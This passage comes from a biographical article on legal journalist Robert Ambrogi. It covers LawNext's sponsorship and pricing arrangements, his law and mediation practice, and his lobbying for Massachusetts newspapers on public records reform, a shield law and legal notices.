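MyCase, LawNext's first sponsor, contacted Ambrogi soon after the first episode, and its advertisements began with episode 13. In the post announcing the deal, Ambrogi (2018) invited other companies to email him about advertising. Ben later helped him earn more from the blog too. By November 2022, Paradigm, which owns PracticePanther and other software for law firms, had sponsored the blog and podcast for more than two years and was also sponsoring the directory.

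The company now sells banner advertisements, podcast spots, sponsored posts, product demonstrations and a press release wire. LawSites (2025) announced the wire in March 2025, just before the Legalweek conference. Companies could submit releases for free during the conference and had to pay afterward.

LawNext's undated price pages carry a 2024 copyright notice, but they include the wire, so they are probably from 2025 or later. They offer these options, among others:

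| What a company buys | Price |
|---|---|
| One press release | $380 |
| One press release and a 15-minute interview with Ambrogi | $1,480 |
| Publishing membership: unlimited press releases, an enhanced directory listing and a press briefing | $2,800 a year |
| Production membership: the above, plus two interviews, a product demonstration and other videos | $8,900 a year |
| Promotion membership: four interviews, more videos and a sponsored post on the LawSites homepage | $13,980 a year |

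The most expensive membership also includes review campaigns, in which a vendor's users get $10 gift cards for reviewing its product. Sponsored posts go into the LawSites newsletters and receive "the same treatment as our own content," according to LawNext. On the same page, LawNext tells companies that they don't have to join to get news coverage, and compares membership to supporting a nonprofit newsroom.

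The site publishes press releases under the issuing company's name. On 3 September 2026, for example, Descrybe (2026) announced that its legal research service was available in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The byline was "Descrybe," whereas Ambrogi's articles have his name, and the text ended with a company founder's contact details. Press releases and Ambrogi's articles use the same page design, but readers can tell them apart by checking the byline.

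O'Keefe wrote in LexBlog's *LawSites, by Ambrogi Turns Nineteen, Today* that companies "clamor to get their stories to Ambrogi." Ambrogi has said that some companies credited his blog with their early success and others blamed it for putting them out of business.

### Sponsors as subjects

LawNext covers some of the companies that pay it. When MyCase bought the accounting company Soluno, LawNext ran the story and an exclusive interview with MyCase's chief executive. Ambrogi also reports often on Clio, which had a paid directory listing in 2022.

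He had at least one such tie before LawNext. ABA Journal lists him as a contributor to the blog of Catalyst, a company in e-discovery (finding and reviewing electronic documents for lawsuits). The entry does not show whether he was a paid consultant.

In February 2018, Ambrogi criticized bloggers and reviewers, telling Chisling that more and more of them were failing to disclose payments from the companies they wrote about or other relationships with them. The interview appeared on the blog of ROSS Intelligence, one of the companies he covered. He also recalled a series of posts accusing a startup's chief executive of fraud, forgery and impersonating a lawyer, which he said led to the company's demise.

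LawSites' *Editorial Integrity* policy states that the site accepts no payment for editorial coverage, does not let advertisers see or change articles before publication, and does not soften stories to keep advertisers. The site labels sponsored content and may earn a commission when readers buy something through certain links. The policy also promises to disclose potential conflicts "when they arise" and to keep the editorial and business teams separate. Ambrogi is involved in both sides, since he writes the news, cofounded the company and conducts the interviews it sells.

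He has openly named his main sponsors. He began the 2018 post about MyCase by apologizing for the "commercial interruption," and he thanked Paradigm and MyCase by name in anniversary posts in 2021 and 2022. However, a reader who came for a single article would not see those posts, and the policy has no rule on where in an article a disclosure should go.

There appears to be no prominent published criticism of these arrangements. Much of the praise for his independence comes from people he has worked with. When O'Keefe announced that he had hired Ambrogi, he wrote that business contacts kept mentioning Ambrogi's integrity. Above the Law, where Ambrogi was a columnist, recommended the directory in *Do We Really Need Another Legal Technology Directory* (2022) because an industry insider ran it.

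### Roles in late 2026

In November 2026 Ambrogi was still writing LawSites and his Above the Law column and hosting LawNext and Legaltech Week, according to the biography on his site. LawNext lists him as publisher of LawSites and LawNext and cofounder of the directory. That month the blog had new articles on Clio's plans to sell AI to courts and on a $176 million investment in Blue J, a tax research company. The same page carried press releases from Litera and Opus 2 and an advertisement for PracticePanther.

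## Law practice, mediation and lobbying for Massachusetts newspapers

Ambrogi has practiced law alongside his publishing since 2004. His lobbying for the state's newspapers is the easiest part of this work to follow, because he did much of it in hearings and in the press. The main sources on his private practice are short descriptions on his own website.

### Media law, arbitration and mediation

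Ambrogi offered three kinds of legal work, according to the Law Office of Robert J. Ambrogi's *Services* page, which has copyright dates of 2005 to 2012. He advised businesses and individuals on media, internet, technology and free speech law. He also advised them on rights and responsibilities in the workplace, the field in which he began his career. As a neutral third party, he decided disputes as an arbitrator and helped parties settle them as a mediator, specializing in employment, media, technology and securities disputes.

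The Law Office of Robert J. Ambrogi's *Experience* page, from the same years, lists seven arbitration and mediation panels:

- the American Arbitration Association, a private organization that supplies arbitrators and mediators
- the National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated stockbrokers
- SquareTrade.com, which handled disputes between online buyers and sellers
- the Massachusetts Board of Conciliation and Arbitration, a state agency for labor disputes
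- the New Hampshire Public Employees Relations Board
- the Virgin Islands Public Employees Relations Board
- the District Court panel of Mediation Works Inc.

A panel is a roster of people available to take cases, so Ambrogi's membership doesn't show how many disputes he handled or how they ended. Part of the list was out of date by 2012, since the securities dealers' association had merged into a new regulator in 2007.

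During those years he also ran a consulting firm, Ambrogi Strategic Media, which offered strategy, training and editorial services to law firms and legal vendors. He wrote about such vendors on LawSites. The website lists no clients, so it is unclear whether he ever consulted for a company he covered.

In two later profiles, IAALS calls him an arbitrator and mediator, and NENPA, the New England newspaper and press association, says he practices media and technology law. Both profiles are undated but mention the Legaltech Week roundtable, so they must be from 2020 or later. Neither mentions employment law, so he may have given it up.

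Ambrogi's law-office website also lists him as a trustee and life fellow of the Massachusetts Bar Foundation, a charity that funds legal aid. In 2004 he joined the Judiciary/Media Committee of the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court. When the media commentator Dan Kennedy complained on television that no blogger had helped draft new guidelines for digital coverage of court proceedings, Ambrogi told him that a blogger had taken part.

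### The Massachusetts Newspaper Publishers Association

Ambrogi is the part-time executive director of the Massachusetts Newspaper Publishers Association (MNPA) and its legislative representative. The trade group lobbies on laws that affect the state's newspapers and keeps a database of the legal notices they publish. In 2018, Ambrogi introduced himself to a state commission by saying, "I proudly represent the failing newspaper industry," and told its members that the MNPA had worked for government transparency since 1972.

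Ambrogi follows bills, testifies at hearings, explains legislation to reporters and warns allies when a bill is in trouble. He did all of this in the campaign to change the state's public records law.

### The public records campaign of 2015 and 2016

The law lets anyone request documents from state agencies, cities and towns. The Legislature had not substantially amended it since 1973, and officials could charge so much that the right meant little. Kennedy cited a Boston Globe report that the State Police wanted $2.7 million for records on breath-testing machines. The lawyer who requested them said other states had charged him at most $75.

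The MNPA belonged to the Massachusetts Freedom of Information Alliance, or MassFOIA, a network of more than 40 groups. Ambrogi helped lead it with representatives of the ACLU of Massachusetts, Common Cause Massachusetts and the New England First Amendment Coalition. In 2015 they backed a bill with three main demands:

- **Fees.** Charges should reflect what it actually costs to produce the records, with limits on charges for blacking out confidential passages.
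- **Deadlines.** Agencies would get 15 days to comply instead of 10, and more for unusually large requests. This was a concession, since agencies routinely ignored the existing deadline.
- **Attorneys' fees.** An agency that wrongly withheld records would have to pay the requester's legal costs. Without this, few people could afford to sue, and 47 other states already provided for it.

The bill did not change the law's exemptions. A legislative committee approved it in July, and the House seemed about to vote on it. Then the Massachusetts Municipal Association, which lobbies for cities and towns, attacked the bill as an "unfunded mandate" that people could use to "harass" local officials. The first objection had some merit, because towns would have to do extra work without extra money from the state. The House canceled the session scheduled for the vote. Ambrogi warned supporters that the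 bill "may now be effectively killed," and he and the other leaders asked their members to call legislators.

That same month, Governor Charlie Baker told state agencies to standardize their fees and name officers to handle requests. Ambrogi called this a step in the right direction but said it would not prevent abuses. The governor's memo did not bind cities and towns, and it set no firm deadlines.

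The House took up a new version in November. Common Dreams' *Massachusetts Lawmakers Plan Vote Today on Public Records Legislation*, a press release from the ACLU, describes the terms. Courts could award attorneys' fees but did not have to. State agencies had to provide the first four hours of staff time free and could charge no more than $25 an hour after that. Municipalities had to provide only two free hours and had no hourly limit. An agency that could not meet the 10-day deadline could take up to 60 days, and a municipality up to 75, far longer than the coalition had proposed.

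Ambrogi called the bill "a mixed bag" and complained of its ambiguities, but he wanted the House to pass it so that the Senate could improve it. The House passed it unanimously.

In 2016 six legislators reconciled the House and Senate versions, and both chambers passed the compromise bill unanimously. The ACLU's announcement, which Kennedy republished, says that the bill limited fees and set time frames for responses. Municipalities could still ask for more time and higher fees. Judges did not have to award attorneys' fees, but the bill presumed that a requester who won would receive them. The coalition therefore got most of what it wanted on enforcement and compromised with the municipalities on cost and time. Ambrogi said the bill would "do a lot to improve access to public records," and Baker approved it.

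### The governor, the Legislature and the courts

The 2016 law did not close the biggest gap. The Legislature was exempt, and the courts and successive governors maintained that they were too. Ambrogi later told Kennedy that reformers had learned during the negotiations that their bill would fail if they tried to end these exemptions. The law instead created a commission of legislators to study them.

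The MNPA, the ACLU, Common Cause and the consumer group MASSPIRG testified together before the commission on 12 September 2018. MASSPIRG's *Joint Testimony* (2018) contains a separate proposal for each branch. The governor's office would follow the same rules as any other executive agency. The courts would open their administrative and financial records, such as contracts and payrolls, but existing rules would still govern case files. The Legislature would open 19 types of records, including financial records, audits, minutes and recorded votes. The list did not include lawmakers' e-mails or their correspondence with constituents.

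Ambrogi presented these proposals and argued that the governor's exemption rested on a misreading of a 1997 court decision, which concerned only questionnaires from applicants for judgeships. By his count, 48 other states applied their records laws to their governors. When the House chair asked how many states had constitutional language on legislative records, Ambrogi said he didn't know.

The question mattered because the best argument for the Legislature's exemption was constitutional. *Senate Public Records Recommendations* (Timilty, Creem and colleagues, 2018) reprints the law professor Lawrence Friedman's version of it. The state constitution protects legislators from any "action or complaint" over their deliberations, and Friedman thought this could include a records request, since lawmakers who feared exposure might speak less honestly. He also argued that the constitution lets each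 chamber set its own rules, including how much of its work to open to the public. The coalition's list largely avoided the first problem by leaving out deliberations, but it did not avoid the second, although Ambrogi told the commission that the Legislature could make the change through its own rules. Friedman was less protective of the governor, who has no executive privilege in Massachusetts.

The commission could not agree on a report, so its Senate members filed their own on December 31, 2018. They found Friedman persuasive and recommended smaller changes, such as longer notice of hearings and online publication of committee votes.

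In July 2020, Ambrogi expected new bills on the exemptions the following January but thought they would fail. "The Legislature has no interest in changing the status quo," he told Kennedy.

Legislators did act in 2026, when they faced a ballot question. Supporters, including State Auditor Diana DiZoglio, had gathered more than 91,000 signatures for the initiative, which became Question 1. Attorney General Andrea Campbell wrote in *Summary of 25-14* that it would make most records of the Legislature and the governor's office public. On 4 May, a majority of the Special Joint Committee on Initiative Petitions (2026) recommended that the Legislature take no action on it.

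The House passed its own records bill in June. In *House Passes Public Records, Audit Authorization Bill*, House Speaker Ron Mariano hoped it would "address an issue that may otherwise come before voters on the ballot." The Senate passed its version on 30 July by 34 votes to 6. CommonWealth Beacon's *Senate ready to open access to legislative records* (2026) explains how that version differed from Question 1. The governor's office would come under the existing law, with an extra exemption for developing policy. The Legislature would have to release only a defined set of "legislative records," many of them already online, and nearly all lawmakers' e-mails would stay secret. Both chambers' bills also included language making them the "sole and exclusive remedy" for obtaining legislative records. Critics saw this as an attempt to override the voters in advance.

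The MNPA, the ACLU and Common Cause supported the records provisions of both bills. When the House announced its bill, all three groups suggested that legislation was preferable to a ballot question. The legislation was narrower, but the Senate bill closely resembled what Ambrogi had proposed in 2018, including the list of legislative records. The groups took no position on the part of the House bill that limited the auditor's power to audit the Legislature.

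Voters approved Question 1 on 3 November with more than 86 percent of the vote (Ruiz-Macias, 2026, *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*). As of the next day, House and Senate negotiators had eight weeks to decide whether to substitute their own version (Lisinski, 2026, *Voters subject governor and Legislature to public records law*). Senate President Karen Spilka would not commit to the law as written, saying "there are details to be worked out" (Adame and Reilly, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly want transparency from the legislature*). DiZoglio had already said she would consider suing if lawmakers passed a narrower bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026, *Ballot Question 1 battle may not end at ballot box*).

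The matter was unresolved at the start of December. Neither chamber held a roll-call vote in the week of 23 November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). The Legislature could still narrow what the voters approved, and a court could consider the constitutional objections. The courts will probably remain exempt either way, because Question 1 and the competing bills cover only the governor and the Legislature.

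### A shield law for reporters

Ambrogi also lobbied for a shield law, which would limit when a court can force journalists to name confidential sources or hand over unpublished notes. When Kennedy wrote about an early version, the Free Flow of Information Act, Ambrogi counted Massachusetts among ten states without such a law. The bill gave strict protection to confidential sources and weaker protection to unpublished notes, with an exception for preventing terrorism.

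The bill would protect anyone "in the regular business" of gathering and publishing news, but it was less clear who that included. Ambrogi thought bloggers could argue they qualified, though he cautioned that the word "business" might require them to be trying to earn some income from their blogs. Kennedy supported the bill without much enthusiasm because he worried that shield laws make journalists look like a privileged class.

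Without a statute, reporters depend on the limited protection state courts have recognized and on how a judge weighs each case. In the murder case against Karen Read, for example, a judge ordered a Boston magazine reporter to turn over notes of an off-the-record interview, then reversed the order. The prosecution still got recordings of the reporter's other interviews.

In July 2026 the Senate accepted one amendment to its records bill, a shield provision. The provision depends on the same negotiations as the rest of the bill. It would require the government to show "clear and convincing evidence" that it needed to know a source's identity and that an overriding public interest justified disclosure. The sponsor, Becca Rausch, said Massachusetts was one of nine states without a shield law, according to Athol Daily News' *Senate passes records access bill* (2026).

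### Legal notices

State law requires governments and others to publish certain legal notices, such as announcements of auctions and requests for bids, in a printed newspaper, and they pay for the space. Kennedy calls these payments a crucial source of revenue for the press and notes that some people founded newspapers to get them.

Supporters of government websites argue that a town can post a notice on its own site for free, and that the public should not have to subsidize newspapers. Falling circulation strengthens this argument. The Bedford Minuteman, which carried Bedford's notices, had fewer than 500 paid subscribers when its owner, Gannett, decided to close it. The Bedford Citizen, a nonprofit news website, had more than 2,000 subscribers to its daily newsletter but could not carry the notices on its own because it had no print edition.

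The MNPA gives four reasons for keeping notices in news outlets. The publisher should be independent of the government, the notice should survive in a permanent archive, all parts of society should have convenient access to it, and someone should be able to swear that it appeared. Kennedy considers this a safeguard against corruption, since officials who control their own notices could hide one or change its wording. Independence and proof of publication are good reasons to use an outside publisher, but neither requires paper, and a weekly with 500 subscribers doesn't give everyone convenient access. Kennedy wanted the law to admit digital-only news outlets, and two legislators were working on such a change. Two later bills would have gone further by letting governments post notices on their own websites without paying any news outlet.

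### The Yankee Quill Award

In 2017 Ambrogi received the Yankee Quill Award from the Academy of New England Journalists. The academy has given the award since 1960 to people who have had a broad influence for good over their careers. Maine Public's *2 Journalists, Colonial Editor are 2017 Yankee Quill Winners* (2017) calls it New England's highest journalistic honor. The other recipients that year were the radio host Robin Young and, posthumously, James Franklin, Benjamin Franklin's older brother and the founder of a newspaper in colonial Boston.

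The award letter, which Ambrogi quoted on his blog, cited his editing at Lawyers USA and Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, his columns and blog posts, and his "successful efforts in overhauling the open meeting and public records laws." Goodman more cautiously credits him with helping to win those changes, which fits better because more than 40 groups took part in the campaign.

At the ceremony in Natick on 12 October, Ambrogi spoke about the bond between lawyers and journalists under a presidential administration that did not want to share information. He said it was a time when "government has little respect for law or journalism." He added that the government was "more secretive than it's ever been" more than 30 years after the federal Freedom of Information Act, though the act was 51 years old.
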